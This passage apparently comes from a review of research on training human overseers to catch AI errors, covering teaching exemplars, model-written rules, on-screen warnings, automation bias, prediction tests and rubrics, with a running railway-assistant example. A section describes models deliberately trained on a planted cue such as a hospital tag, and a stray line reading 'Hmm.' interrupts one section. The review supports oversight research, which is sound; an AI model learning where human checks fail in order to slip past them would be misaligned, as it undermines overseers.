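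It isn't clear which part of the design helped. When the AI was wrong, the second assistant still gave its strongest arguments to the wrong provision, and it often had little to say about the others. The gain may therefore have come mainly from not recommending an answer. The results also reveal little about false alarms, because the researchers excluded some people for reporting harmless posts. People's written reasons were no better with either assistant than without AI. (The paper's abstract suggests that the ordinary assistant can make those reasons worse, but the results show no reliable difference.)

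The railway could try the same idea with examples, by always showing the most similar question the assistant had answered correctly beside the most similar one it had got wrong. The overseer would then see a reason for doubt every time. But she would lose the most useful signal in Chen and colleagues' experiment, which was how many of the nearest cases were failures. When their participants saw one failure and one success beside a wrong prediction, they correctly rejected it only five times out of 22. Showing the nearest checked cases, whatever their outcome, and clearly marking the failures seems better.

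## Training overseers before they start: sample failures, written rules and experience of breakdowns

Similar past cases can warn an overseer about a new answer only if software finds them and she reads them every time. With training, she instead studies some of the assistant's failures, or rules about them, before she starts. Nobody can study every failure, so whoever designs the training should choose the few that will improve the most decisions.

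### Choosing which failures to show

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, treat this choice as a mathematical problem. Solving it requires a model of how people learn from cases, and they took theirs from research suggesting that people make complex decisions by recalling similar experiences. In the model, a person starts with a habit, such as using the AI whenever she doubts her own answer. Each teaching case adds a lesson, either to use the AI or to decide for herself, and the lesson applies only to new cases that are similar enough. When no teaching case is similar enough, she falls back on her habit:

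$$r(z) = \begin{cases} \text{vote of the similar teaching cases} & \text{if there are any} \\ g_0(z) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $z$ is the new case, $g_0$ is the habit, and $r(z)$ is 1 if she uses the AI and 0 if she decides for herself. Teaching case $i$ counts in the vote if its similarity to $z$ exceeds a limit $\gamma_i$, which marks the edge of the region the lesson covers. More similar cases have more weight.

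The software chooses teaching cases greedily, one at a time. At each step, it tries every candidate case with every possible region around it and keeps the combination that would most reduce the simulated learner's remaining errors. A setting called α is the minimum share of cases in each region that must call for the same decision, so an α of 0.8 requires at least 80%.

Suppose the railway's overseer accepts every answer the assistant gives, but would get all the refund and missed-connection questions right herself. Of the assistant's 20 errors, 12 are among 15 refund questions, five are among six questions about missed connections, and three are scattered. The software would pick a refund failure first, because that lesson would correct 12 decisions. A second refund failure would correct nothing more, so the software would pick a missed-connection failure next. With α at 0.8, the refund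 region could include all 15 questions. With α at 1, it would have to shrink to exclude the three that the assistant answered correctly.

If every region is perfectly consistent and learners generalise no further than it allows, choosing cases greedily achieves at least 63% (1 − 1/e) of the error reduction possible with the best set of the same size. One simulation modelled a person who recognised six of ten kinds of object perfectly in small photos and guessed at the rest. Teaching this person with four selected cases raised their joint accuracy with the AI from 91.0% to 96.3%, while perfect decisions about when to use the AI would have given 97.9%. Eight random cases gave 95.3%, so careful selection mostly saved teaching time.

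### Turning a failure into a lesson

Real trainees may not learn as they do in the model, so the teaching method is designed to show them how far each lesson extends. A trainee first answers a question or hands it to the AI. She then sees the correct answer, the AI's answer and whether she should have used the AI. Next she sees two more cases, one just inside the region where the lesson applies and one just outside it, along with the ten words that matter most in that region. Finally, she writes a rule in her own words, which she has to work out from the examples herself, as Clement's story readers did.

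Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag tested this with 150 online workers, who answered questions about Wikipedia passages. The simulated AI was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the others. One group of 50 went through nine teaching cases with all four steps. Another 50 saw 18 cases with important words highlighted, but weren't shown how far each lesson extended. This group solved nine of the cases and wrote lessons from them, and only read the other nine. The last 50 got no teaching.

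Everyone then answered 15 questions, and the AI was wrong on eight of them. People in the four-step group had to decide whether to use the AI without seeing its answer, though their own written lessons stayed on the screen. People who had no teaching could see the AI's answer before deciding. The F1 scores below run from 0 to 100 and give partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one.

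| Group | Overall score | Score when answering themselves | Score when using the AI | Questions given to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-step teaching | 58.2 | 67.6 | 50.7 | 55% |
| – wrote the right lessons (25 people) | 62.8 | 73.9 | 53.4 | 53% |
| – did not (25 people) | 53.5 | 60.6 | 50.0 | 59% |
| Cases with highlighted words | 52.9 | 56.9 | 48.1 | 45% |
| No teaching, AI's answer visible | 57.6 | 57.6 | 57.8 | 49% |

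The right lesson was always that the AI was good or bad at a certain topic. Half of the four-step group found the right lessons, compared with 14 of 50 people in the group that saw only highlighted words, so the extra material on each region probably helped. Of the others in the four-step group, 14 wrote lessons that were too broad (such as "AI is good at people" when the topic was musicians), too narrow, or about the type of question, and 11 wrote something irrelevant.

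In the four-step group, people who wrote the right lessons scored 9 points higher than the rest. The lessons may not have caused the difference, because careful readers may both write better lessons and answer more questions correctly. The group as a whole only matched the untaught group. Its members did well on the questions they kept for themselves, which suggests they had learned when their own answer would be better, but they did worse than untaught people on the questions they gave to the AI.

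We can roughly convert these results into hits and false alarms, because the AI's score of 46.7 is what it would get if its wrong answers earned no partial credit. A hit here means someone answered a question herself when the AI would have got it wrong, and a false alarm means she did so when the AI would have got it right.

| Group | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-step teaching | 49% | 40% | about 0.2 |
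| – wrote the right lessons | 53% | 39% | about 0.4 |
| – did not | 45% | 37% | about 0.2 |
| Cases with highlighted words | 56% | 53% | about 0.1 |
| No teaching, AI's answer visible | 61% | 39% | about 0.6 |

Even people who had written the right lessons, and had them in front of them, gave the AI almost half of the questions it would get wrong. Mozannar and colleagues note that these people often didn't follow their own advice. Untaught people separated right from wrong answers somewhat better, presumably because they could compare the AI's answer with the passage, as overseers normally can. A more relevant experiment would show all participants the AI's answers and teach only half the participants.

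An earlier experiment mentioned in the same paper provides some evidence that teaching helps people detect errors. Seven handpicked examples made people better at detecting the failures of an AI that answered questions about images.

### Rules written by a language model

If half of the trainees can't find the lesson in a set of cases, the trainer could tell them what it is. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, automated this with software that finds regions of the data where people should change how much they rely on the model, and a language model that describes those regions.

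The software needs records of how people do the task alone and when they use the AI without training. It then looks for regions where people's present habits reduce accuracy the most. Each region must be neither too small nor too large, and the same decision must be right for most of its cases. If the railway's overseers already double-checked every refund answer, a lesson about refunds would not improve their accuracy, even though the assistant often gets refund questions wrong.

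The language model writes a description of a region from captions or summaries of 15 cases inside it and five outside. To find where the description is inaccurate, the software searches for the outside case that fits it best and the inside case that fits it worst. It adds both to the prompt, and the language model writes a new description.

For example, one region consisted of photos of highways at night with no cars. The first description mentioned the highway, the night and the weather but not the empty road, because the captions mentioned cars only when there were some. The software then found a photo from outside the region, of a city street full of cars at night, that fitted the description too well. After two rewrites, the description specified an uncongested highway. In another test, where the region was photos containing an apple, the model's description was "fruit" without cases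 from outside the region and "apple" with them. A person who writes rules for overseers could likewise look for correct answers that the draft rule would wrongly cover.

The training combined examples with rules. Trainees judged a case, learned whether they and the AI had been right, and then read a description of the wider region with advice on whether to rely on the AI there. They could also browse more cases from the region. Afterwards they repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

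Mozannar and colleagues tested the method on two tasks. In the first, 50 people per condition looked for traffic lights in blurred photos of roads and could see the AI's answer and confidence. In the second, participants answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, which gave a one-sentence reason for each answer. Some participants also saw recommendations on screen about whether to rely on the AI.

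| Condition | Traffic lights: correct | Exam questions: correct |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| With AI, after training | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| With AI, after training, with recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| With AI and recommendations, no training | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| With AI, after cases and feedback without rules | 80.4% | not tested |

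Training raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 percentage points, the only statistically significant improvement over working with the AI untrained (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple tests). The last row comes closest to testing examples alone against examples with rules. People who saw only cases and feedback scored 2.2 points lower than those who also read the rules, but this gap could easily be due to chance. Their cases also came from a different method of finding regions, so even a larger gap wouldn't isolate the effect of the rules.

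After training, people pressed the button to use the AI's answer on 25.5% of the photos, compared with 16.5% without training. The training may have worked mainly by persuading people to use the AI where it was good, but the published averages don't separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

Everyone, including the untrained people, had read a card that listed the AI's accuracy on different kinds of photo, such as 62% when there were one to four traffic lights and 86% when there were none. This is a rule about where the AI fails, but it is almost useless here, because someone who can't see whether a blurred photo contains a traffic light can't count them. A rule about highways at night is easier to apply, because a person can recognise a highway without knowing the answer to the question. The same is true of the railway's rule about refunds, but to apply a rule to check "answers that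 leave out an exception", an overseer would already need to know the exception.

Training made no difference on the exam questions. People knew much less than the AI, so even when they were correctly warned, they often had no better answer. GPT-3.5 also sometimes wrote that it couldn't answer, so people already had a warning in those cases. Showing people the recommendations without training may even have done harm. Accuracy was about 5 points lower than with the AI alone, though the drop was not significant after correction (p = 0.101), and each question took 6 seconds longer.

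### One-line warnings

Instead of giving overseers lessons, a company could tell them the AI's weak spots. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested short warnings, such as a statement that the model is 20% accurate on a certain type of item. The warnings appeared beside the relevant items during the task, so the experiment tested on-screen rules rather than memory of training.

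Each of the 225 participants did one of three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images or identifying birds. A third worked without AI, a third saw the AI's answers, and a third saw both the answers and the warnings. Each person judged 30 items. The simulated AI was wrong on one of the 20 ordinary items, on three of five in one weak spot, and on four of five in another. In the review task, the weak spots were very short reviews and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. In the bird task, they were two kinds of wren and two kinds of woodpecker.

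People given the AI's answers and the warnings were more accurate than people working alone, by about 14 percentage points on reviews and about 8 on birds. There was no difference on satellite images, where people were already about 90% accurate without help. But adding warnings to the AI's answers did not make people significantly more accurate overall on any of the tasks.

On fake reviews, the warnings did not measurably improve accuracy on the items they flagged. On ordinary reviews, people with warnings were about 20 points more accurate than people without AI. People who had the AI without warnings also gained about 13 points, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the warnings. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that warnings about a few weak spots made the AI seem more dependable elsewhere, which is a plausible explanation for the rest.

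Surprisingly, people didn't make better use of the warnings. A review is either fake or genuine, so anyone told that the AI was 20% accurate on a certain type of review could have chosen the opposite answer every time and been right 80% of the time. Doing this in both weak spots would have given seven correct answers out of ten, without any skill at spotting fakes. Cabrera and colleagues think participants didn't know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. A warning may need to include what to do next, like the railway's instruction that overseers check the company's terms.

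The bird warnings did this better, because they named the two species the AI confused. On the woodpeckers, people who saw only the AI's answers did worse than people working alone. Those who also saw the warnings did not, so the warnings seem to have kept the AI from misleading them. This is the clearest evidence in the experiment that a rule helped people catch errors, but it comes from five items per person in groups of about 25 people. The wren warnings had no significant effect.

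People rated the AI about equally trustworthy and helpful with and without warnings, even on the task where the warnings helped them.

### Guidelines and examples in the same experiment

*Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) compares the two formats much more directly. The researchers trained people to spot fake hotel reviews, using patterns from a machine-learning model and earlier research. The title refers to a clue in the data. People who invent a stay in Chicago tend to name the city, while real guests mention particular places.

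The experiment divided 480 people into six groups of 80. One group got no training. Another read six guidelines for spotting fake hotel reviews, for example that fake reviews dwell on matters outside the hotel, such as a husband or a business trip, and that genuine ones give more concrete detail about the room. Three groups instead judged whether ten sample reviews were genuine. After each one they saw the correct answer and the model's answer, with the words that had most influenced the model highlighted. These groups differed only in how the researchers chose the samples: at random, to cover as many important words as possible, or to repeat important words at intervals. The last group got both the guidelines and the samples with repeated words. Everyone then judged 20 new reviews without help.

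All five trained groups were right about 60% of the time, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. Only the people who had read the guidelines (p = 0.018) or studied random samples (p = 0.007) did significantly better than untrained people, while the group that got both did not (p = 0.10). The results did not support any of Lai and colleagues' three predictions, which were that examples would beat guidelines, that carefully chosen examples would beat random ones, and that the combination would do best.

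Participants nevertheless liked the combination. About 90% of those who got it called the training useful, compared with 74% across all trained groups. They were significantly more positive than people who had studied only randomly chosen samples, although that group showed the strongest evidence of improvement. A company that chose its training based on trainees' opinions would probably have picked the combination and gained no measurable benefit from the extra material.

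A smaller study in which 16 graduate students thought aloud suggests why neither format helped much. All eight who had read guidelines remembered some and tried to apply them, but those who had read only guidelines said there were too many to remember and wanted them on screen. Seven of the 12 who had studied examples memorised words such as "Chicago" or looked for matching patterns. All 12 were confused about why the highlighted words indicated that a review was genuine or fake. Some worked out general rules that resembled the guidelines, while others invented doubtful ones, such as that nobody would take the time to write a long fake review. These difficulties match those in the learning experiments, where rules were hard to apply and examples drew attention to surface features.

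On-screen help had a larger effect than training. In a second experiment, 480 more people got the combined training, and some then saw coloured highlights marking words that suggested a fake or a genuine review. Accuracy rose from about 60% to about 70% with the highlights. Also showing the model's answer didn't significantly improve accuracy further, and people remained well below the model's 86%.

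Neither experiment taught people about the model's mistakes. The model had classified all ten sample reviews correctly, and the guidelines described fake reviews, not the model's weak spots. The near tie between guidelines and examples is therefore evidence about teaching a task, and it may not hold for teaching people where a system fails.

### Being told about failures and living through them

In the training described so far, people study failures safely and soon learn the answer. Control-room researchers have tested a harsher method, in which the system fails without warning while the trainee is relying on it.

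In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, named the fault and suggested a repair. The students could also check gas flows, tank levels and other readings themselves. They spent a four-hour session learning to find and manage faults by hand, and used the aid in a session on a different day.

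All the students heard that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it. During practice with the aid, it raised no alarm for two of ten faults for half of the students, and the experimenter told them afterwards what they had missed. For the other half, it worked perfectly. Everyone then ran the system for 100 minutes. The aid handled the first nine faults correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth.

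| Error | Only warned of failures | Warned and had experienced missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

Having experienced missed alarms made a large difference to how people handled the first fault the alarm missed. With only about ten people per group, the size of the effect is uncertain, but chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large (p < 0.01). People with this experience also looked at the system's readings more often when no alarm was on, about 19 times a minute compared with 14.

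By the second missed fault, the warned group had almost caught up. They seem to have learned from a single failure on the job what they had not learned from the warning. That is encouraging when the first failure does little harm, such as a wrong answer about a refund that the railway can still pay, but much less so in a spacecraft, where the first failure could be serious.

People in this experiment heard only that the aid could fail, not when or how, so the warning was much less specific than the rule about refunds. The result shows that people who have heard a vague warning may still act as if the system never fails, and that experiencing two failures can change this. It doesn't show that examples work better than specific rules. Practice at finding faults without an alarm, followed by feedback, may also have helped.

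Experience of missed alarms did not protect people from the wrong diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues compare this result with an earlier experiment of theirs, in which trainees saw wrong diagnoses during practice instead. Those trainees later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only heard a warning, but they didn't check the system more often when no alarm was on. Each group of trainees learned to distrust the function that had failed during practice and kept trusting the other.

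This specificity is partly useful, because overseers who distrusted everything would raise many false alarms. But it means that training needs to include each important kind of failure. Suppose the railway's assistant also marks answers it is unsure about. It can then give a wrong answer with or without the mark. An overseer who has practised only on marked errors may read marked answers carefully and still approve unmarked ones at a glance.

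### Checking without noticing

A rule that tells people to check helps little if checking becomes routine. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids*, most of the people who followed the wrong diagnosis had not looked at all the readings they needed, but about a fifth had. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) found a much higher share in a later experiment with 56 students and a newer version of the same simulator. When the aid gave its first wrong diagnosis, 18 people followed it, and 11 of them had opened every reading needed to prove it wrong.

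People who caught the error spent more time on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while people who missed it spent the same time as usual. Manzey and colleagues compare this to looking without seeing. They think the people who missed the error kept following the procedure they had learned but stopped paying attention to the readings.

A follow-up questioned 88 students immediately after they accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis. The results suggested that some people who accepted it hadn't checked everything, some had checked everything without taking it in, and some had noticed the contradiction but sided with the aid. A rule that lists the necessary checks mainly helps people who don't check everything. The follow-up also found that a failure changes people's behaviour more than a run of correct advice does, which is a reason to include failures in training even if they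 are rare at work.

At the railway, the rule to check refund answers against the company's terms could fail in the same way. An overseer could open the familiar terms for each refund answer and approve it without comparing the numbers. She would still appear fully compliant in a log of opened pages. Seeing the 40-minute case beforehand might help by showing her what a mismatch looks like. Planting a wrong answer among her practice questions and telling her afterwards that she approved it would probably help more, though none of these experiments tested that on written answers.

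Training is unlikely to solve the problem completely. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that automation bias, the tendency to give automated advice too much weight, affects both novices and experts and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The simulator results are consistent with this if "prevented" means eliminated, because 18% of the people who had experienced missed alarms still overlooked the next one. The review also found that people monitor automation less well when other tasks compete for their attention. The simulator's users had two such tasks, and many overseers at work have more.

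### Explaining why the system fails

Seeing failures can also make people too suspicious. In three studies reported in *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), students at Cameron University judged whether slides of terrain contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid judged the same slides. The students trusted it at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted even reliable aids.

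Explaining to students why the aid might err removed much of this distrust, and they relied on the aid more, even when their trust was unwarranted. Both effects may only be changes in response bias. Seeing errors may make people more likely to reject the aid's verdicts, whether right or wrong, and an explanation may make them more likely to accept them.

An explanation of why an aid errs resembles a rule because it covers many cases at once, but it doesn't necessarily help overseers see which of the aid's verdicts are wrong. If the railway tells overseers that the assistant confuses old and new refund terms, they can look for old limits in its answers. Telling them only that language models sometimes misread documents gives them a reason to forgive mistakes but doesn't help them find any.

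Even the more useful explanation could lead an overseer to relax about everything else, if she believes she now knows the assistant's one weakness. Cabrera and colleagues suspect their participants did this with ordinary reviews. Relaxing would have done little harm in that experiment, because the AI was wrong on only one of the 20 ordinary items. But the railway's assistant might have other weaknesses that nobody has found yet. To find out whether the refund lesson has made overseers careless about them, the company would have to plant wrong answers on other topics and count how many the overseers approve.

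## Tests of whether people can predict a whole model and find its hidden faults

Before a company can warn its overseers about an AI system's weaknesses, someone has to find them, which is a different job from checking answers. The railway's overseer checks whether one refund answer is right, while a person looking for weaknesses tries to work out how the assistant tends to handle refund questions and how it might handle ones that no passenger has sent yet.

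Researchers study this wider judgement in two ways. In prediction tests, people see some of a model's behaviour, then predict its output on new inputs. In fault-finding tests, researchers know or can measure what is wrong with a model, and they check whether other people can identify the fault.

### Rules for predicting a model

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, devised a kind of if-then rule for the first job. An anchor is a list of conditions that practically settles a model's prediction, whatever the rest of the input contains. If a film review includes both "not" and "bad", for instance, one model nearly always classes it as positive. Here are some anchors for three other models:

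| Task | If | The model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Never married, no capital gains or losses | $50,000 or less |
| Income | In the US, married, works more than 45 hours a week | More than $50,000 |
| Re-arrest after prison | Male, black, unmarried, one to five priors, crime not against property | Re-arrest |
| Loans | Credit score of 649 or less | Bad loan |

Formally, a rule $A$ is an anchor for a case $x$ if $x$ satisfies the rule and

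$$P\big(f(z) = f(x) \mid A(z) = 1\big) \ge \tau$$

where $f$ is the model and $z$ is a randomly altered version of $x$. Ribeiro and colleagues set $\tau$ at 0.95, so the prediction must stay the same in at least 95% of the altered versions that still satisfy the rule. Their software starts with no conditions, adds one at a time, and tries the candidate rules on altered inputs until it finds some that are reliable enough. Among those, it prefers the rule that covers the most cases.

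Like the rules in Cau and Spano's loan experiment, an anchor shows people what the model will predict, but not whether the prediction is correct.

To test anchors, Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 students with some training in machine learning to predict the outputs of the income and re-arrest models. For each model, the students first saw ten predictions, then one explanation, then a second. After each step they predicted the model's output for ten new cases, and they could answer "I don't know" if they weren't very confident. Each student saw anchors for one model and, for the other, feature weights from LIME, a method that lists how strongly a few features raised or lowered the prediction.

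| Explanations seen | Income: answered | Income: right when they answered | Re-arrest: answered | Re-arrest: right when they answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 55% | 64% | 83% |
| One set of weights | 89% | 68% | 55% | 98% |
| One anchor | 43% | 100% | 25% | 98% |
| Two sets of weights | 79% | 90% | 63% | 73% |
| Two anchors | 62% | 87% | 45% | 96% |

People who saw anchors were rarely wrong and worked quickly, taking about 13 seconds per income prediction after one anchor, compared with 29 after one set of weights. They also declined to predict much more often. Multiplying the columns gives the rough share of all cases that people predicted correctly. After two explanations of the income model, that share was about 54% with anchors and 71% with weights, and people predicted wrongly in about 8% of cases with either format. On re-arrests, the two formats led to similar shares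 of correct predictions, but people predicted wrongly in about 17% of cases with weights and 2% with anchors.

So people didn't learn more about the model overall from anchors, but they did get better at recognising what they had not learned, which is valuable in an overseer. Anchors helped with this because a rule, unlike a list of weights, includes the conditions under which it applies.

Anchors are least informative about doubtful cases, though. For one man whom the income model put just above the dividing line, with a 57% probability, the anchor needed nine conditions, including his age band, race and type of job, so it would apply to hardly anyone else. If a model's probabilities are reasonably accurate, it makes many of its mistakes on cases like this.

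### Rules and examples in the same prediction test

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) compared anchors with examples, which Ribeiro and colleagues had not done. They used a stricter test, in which 32 undergraduates had to answer every question. Hase and Bansal also balanced the cases so that the model was wrong on half of them, which meant that nobody could do well just by working out the true answer.

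The models classified film reviews as positive or negative and people's incomes as above or below $50,000. The five kinds of explanation were anchors, LIME weights, prototypes, a series of small edits that would reverse the prediction, and all of these together. A prototype is an example, a stored case that the model treats as most similar to the current one. Along with the prototype, people saw which features mattered most to the match.

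In one task, people studied 16 of the model's predictions and then forecast what it would predict for new inputs. Next they saw explanations of the same 16 predictions and repeated the forecasts. In the other task, people saw an input and the model's prediction, then predicted what the model would do with an altered version of the input, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one. Before seeing any explanations, they were right about 70% of the time on new inputs and 63% on altered ones. The table shows how many percentage points the explanations added.

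| Explanation | Film reviews | Income | New inputs | Altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototypes | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| LIME weights | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Edits that reverse the prediction | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All together | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

(The first two columns and the last two divide the same answers in different ways.)

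The experiment doesn't show that either format is better. Only two of these 20 changes were statistically significant, the gain on incomes from weights and the gain on altered inputs from prototypes, and chance alone would produce about one. The prototypes' lead over anchors on altered inputs is also much smaller than the uncertainty in either figure, about 8 points each way. The prototypes came from a separate model, built to classify inputs by their similarity to stored cases, so the two groups were apparently not predicting the same thing.

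One item shows how a rule can fail to apply to a new case. The model had classed a sentence about a "bittersweet" film as positive, and the anchor consisted of that one word. The altered version called the film "teary" instead, so people could not use the anchor to predict the model's answer, which switched to negative. The prototype was no more helpful. It was a sentence praising a different film, with no words marked as important, and people had to guess what the two sentences had in common. Across all the formats, seven of 13 answers to this item were right.

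Hase and Bansal suggest that prototypes may help only when people can see them beside the input. In the task with new inputs, people had to remember what they had learned from the 16 explained cases, and some said this was hard. Similarly, neither rules nor examples clearly helped people predict new cases in Van der Waa and colleagues' study.

People's ratings of the explanations were again a poor guide to how much the explanations helped. The combined format got some of the highest ratings but did not clearly help anyone. A rating of 5 rather than 4 on a seven-point scale was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −3 and +5 percentage points.

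The railway could run the altered-input test on its own assistant. Staff would see the assistant's answer about a 40-minute delay, then predict its answer for a 25-minute delay or a night train. The models in these experiments chose from a handful of possible outputs, but the assistant writes paragraphs, so staff would have to predict something specific, such as whether it grants the refund.

### Easier to predict, harder to correct

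In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 people. They mostly found that people who were better at predicting a model were worse at noticing when it went wrong.

Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that used either two features or eight. The two versions gave the same predictions for nearly all the apartments. Some participants saw the model's formula, which in the two-feature version added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Others saw only the predictions. The formula is a rule in the broad sense because it covers every apartment, though it isn't an if-then statement.

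In the first two experiments, people who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting the model's prices. They didn't follow the model any more closely than others on ordinary apartments, although they would have been more accurate if they had. The model priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms far too high because the two extra bathrooms added $700,000. People who saw a formula corrected this error less than people who saw only the model's prediction.

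The difference disappeared in the third experiment, where people estimated all the prices themselves before hearing about the model. In the fourth, some people saw a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They corrected the price more than people who didn't see the message, and seeing the formula made no clear difference among them. Among people who didn't see the message, those shown the formula corrected the price less, as before.

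Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula gave people so many numbers that they overlooked the odd layout. This explanation fits all four experiments, though the message may have worked partly by telling people to adjust. The message also appeared only on apartments that the model overpriced, so nobody knows whether it would have led people to change good predictions for unusual apartments.

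The formula was very useful to the researchers, however, who came up with the three-bathroom apartment after noticing how much weight it gave to bathrooms. The same description of a model can help someone looking for weaknesses and distract someone checking cases one by one. A company might do well to give the full description to the people who test the system, and only a short warning about unusual cases to the overseers.

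### Looking for a false cue

A linear formula with two features is easy to search for weaknesses. Most modern models have no such formula, and they often rely on features that have no real connection to the task. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, mention a hip fracture detection model that relied on the type of scanner.

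To test whether explanations reveal such a fault, the researchers built models that had it. For example, they pasted a hospital's tag onto every hand X-ray in the training data from a child who had not reached puberty. A model trained on these images learned to rely on the tag instead of the bones. Other models learned to rely on a striped pattern or a blurred background. The researchers counted a model as faulty if adding the cue to an image changed the prediction to the matching category more than 85% of the time.

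They examined feature highlights, influential training examples and concept scores. Influential examples are the training items that most affected a particular prediction. A concept score measures how much the model's predictions for a category depend on something the user has named, such as the tag. It is the closest of the three to a rule because it describes a whole category of predictions.

All three methods can miss the tag if the user doesn't already suspect it. Such a user won't ask for a concept score for the tag and may never choose a tagged X-ray to inspect, and the highlights can't mark a tag that isn't in the image. The highlights also raised false alarms, often marking the tag even when the model didn't rely on it.

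The experiment with people had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model. They looked at models that classified dogs by breed and rated how likely they were to recommend each one for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some had heard that the model might rely on false cues. The table gives median ratings.

| Help | Not warned: sound model | Not warned: faulty model | Warned: sound model | Warned: faulty model |
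|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Highlights | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The typical rating of the faulty model became unfavourable only among people who had both the warning and the concept scores. Highlights moved the typical rating from favourable to neutral.

The bottom row is the most relevant to examples. People who saw influential training examples rated the faulty model lower than people who saw only predictions did, but their median rating was 3 for both the faulty model and the sound one. In signal detection terms, the examples seem to have changed people's response bias without improving their sensitivity. Medians on a five-point scale are crude and could hide a real difference, but there is no sign of one here.

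These examples weren't failures, and nobody had chosen them to expose the fault. Suppose the railway's assistant had learned to refuse refunds whenever a message contained a booking reference, because most refused claims in its training data had included one. An overseer could read many examples about delays and refunds without noticing this. Two messages identical except for the booking reference would reveal it at once, but only someone who already suspected the booking reference would think to write them.

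### Wrong theories from real failures

Another way to look for an unknown weakness is to gather a model's failures and ask what they have in common. Software can help by grouping failures that look alike. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023), 15 computer science students looked at such groups from a model that detects objects in photos, and wrote down where they thought the model was weak. Each group contained 20 photos of the same kind of object, and the model had missed the object in most of them.

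Hmm.

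## Scoring guides and sample answers for judging open-ended work

In most of the experiments so far, the AI's output was a single choice, such as a bird species or a loan decision. Many overseers of language models instead judge essays, code or long reports, which can be good in most respects and still contain a serious mistake. For this kind of work, a rule is usually part of a written policy or a scoring guide, or rubric, which lists what good work must do. An example is a graded sample, which teachers call an exemplar, or a precedent, which is a past decision on a similar case.

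### One answer, marked two ways

Suppose a passenger who arrived 50 minutes late asks the railway's assistant how to get her money back. The assistant apologises, says she qualifies because she was delayed by more than 30 minutes, links to the claim form and asks her to send it within 28 days. All of this is right except the deadline, which is 14 days.

One reviewer's guide gives one point each for a clear yes or no, the correct delay limit, instructions for claiming, and a deadline. The answer includes a deadline, so it gets that point along with the other three.

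A second reviewer has two graded samples. The strong one answers a similar question fully and politely and gives the 14-day deadline. The weak one is curt and leaves out the claim form. The new answer looks much like the strong sample, so she will probably give it full marks too, unless she compares them closely enough to notice that the deadlines differ.

The reviewer would catch the error using the guide if its last item read "a deadline of 14 days". The strong sample would not help her if it came from a question about lost luggage. In this case, having the right fact in front of her matters most, and either format can supply it.

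Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, found something similar when AI graders marked answers to 24 open-ended exam questions. Nearly all of the rubric's benefit came from the official answer. An official answer is closer to a sample than to a rule, but it covers only one question. Human reviewers have no official answer to compare with a 40-page report that a model has just written, so they often need more general help.

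### Revising with a rubric, samples or both

Lipnevich, McCallen and colleagues (2013) compared the two formats directly in *Mind the gap!*, though with students improving their own work. One hundred students on child development courses drafted a two- to three-page research proposal. They then received a rubric, three sample proposals or both, and had five days to revise.

The rubric described three levels of performance on each of ten criteria, such as study design and grammar. The samples were a weak, an average and an excellent proposal, based on the same rubric. Two graders scored both drafts out of 30.

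| Help | Students | First draft | Second draft | Improvement in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric | 36 | 18.9 | 24.6 | 1.54 |
| Samples | 32 | 19.0 | 22.9 | 1.04 |
| Both | 32 | 18.7 | 22.3 | 1.04 |

The rubric group did significantly better than the other two. (Lipnevich and colleagues give p < 0.01 for the overall difference between groups, but their F value of 4.0 corresponds to about 0.02.) The study had no group without help because the university's ethics board didn't allow one. But in an earlier experiment by two of the researchers, students who revised an essay without feedback didn't improve, so the second attempt alone probably doesn't explain the gains.

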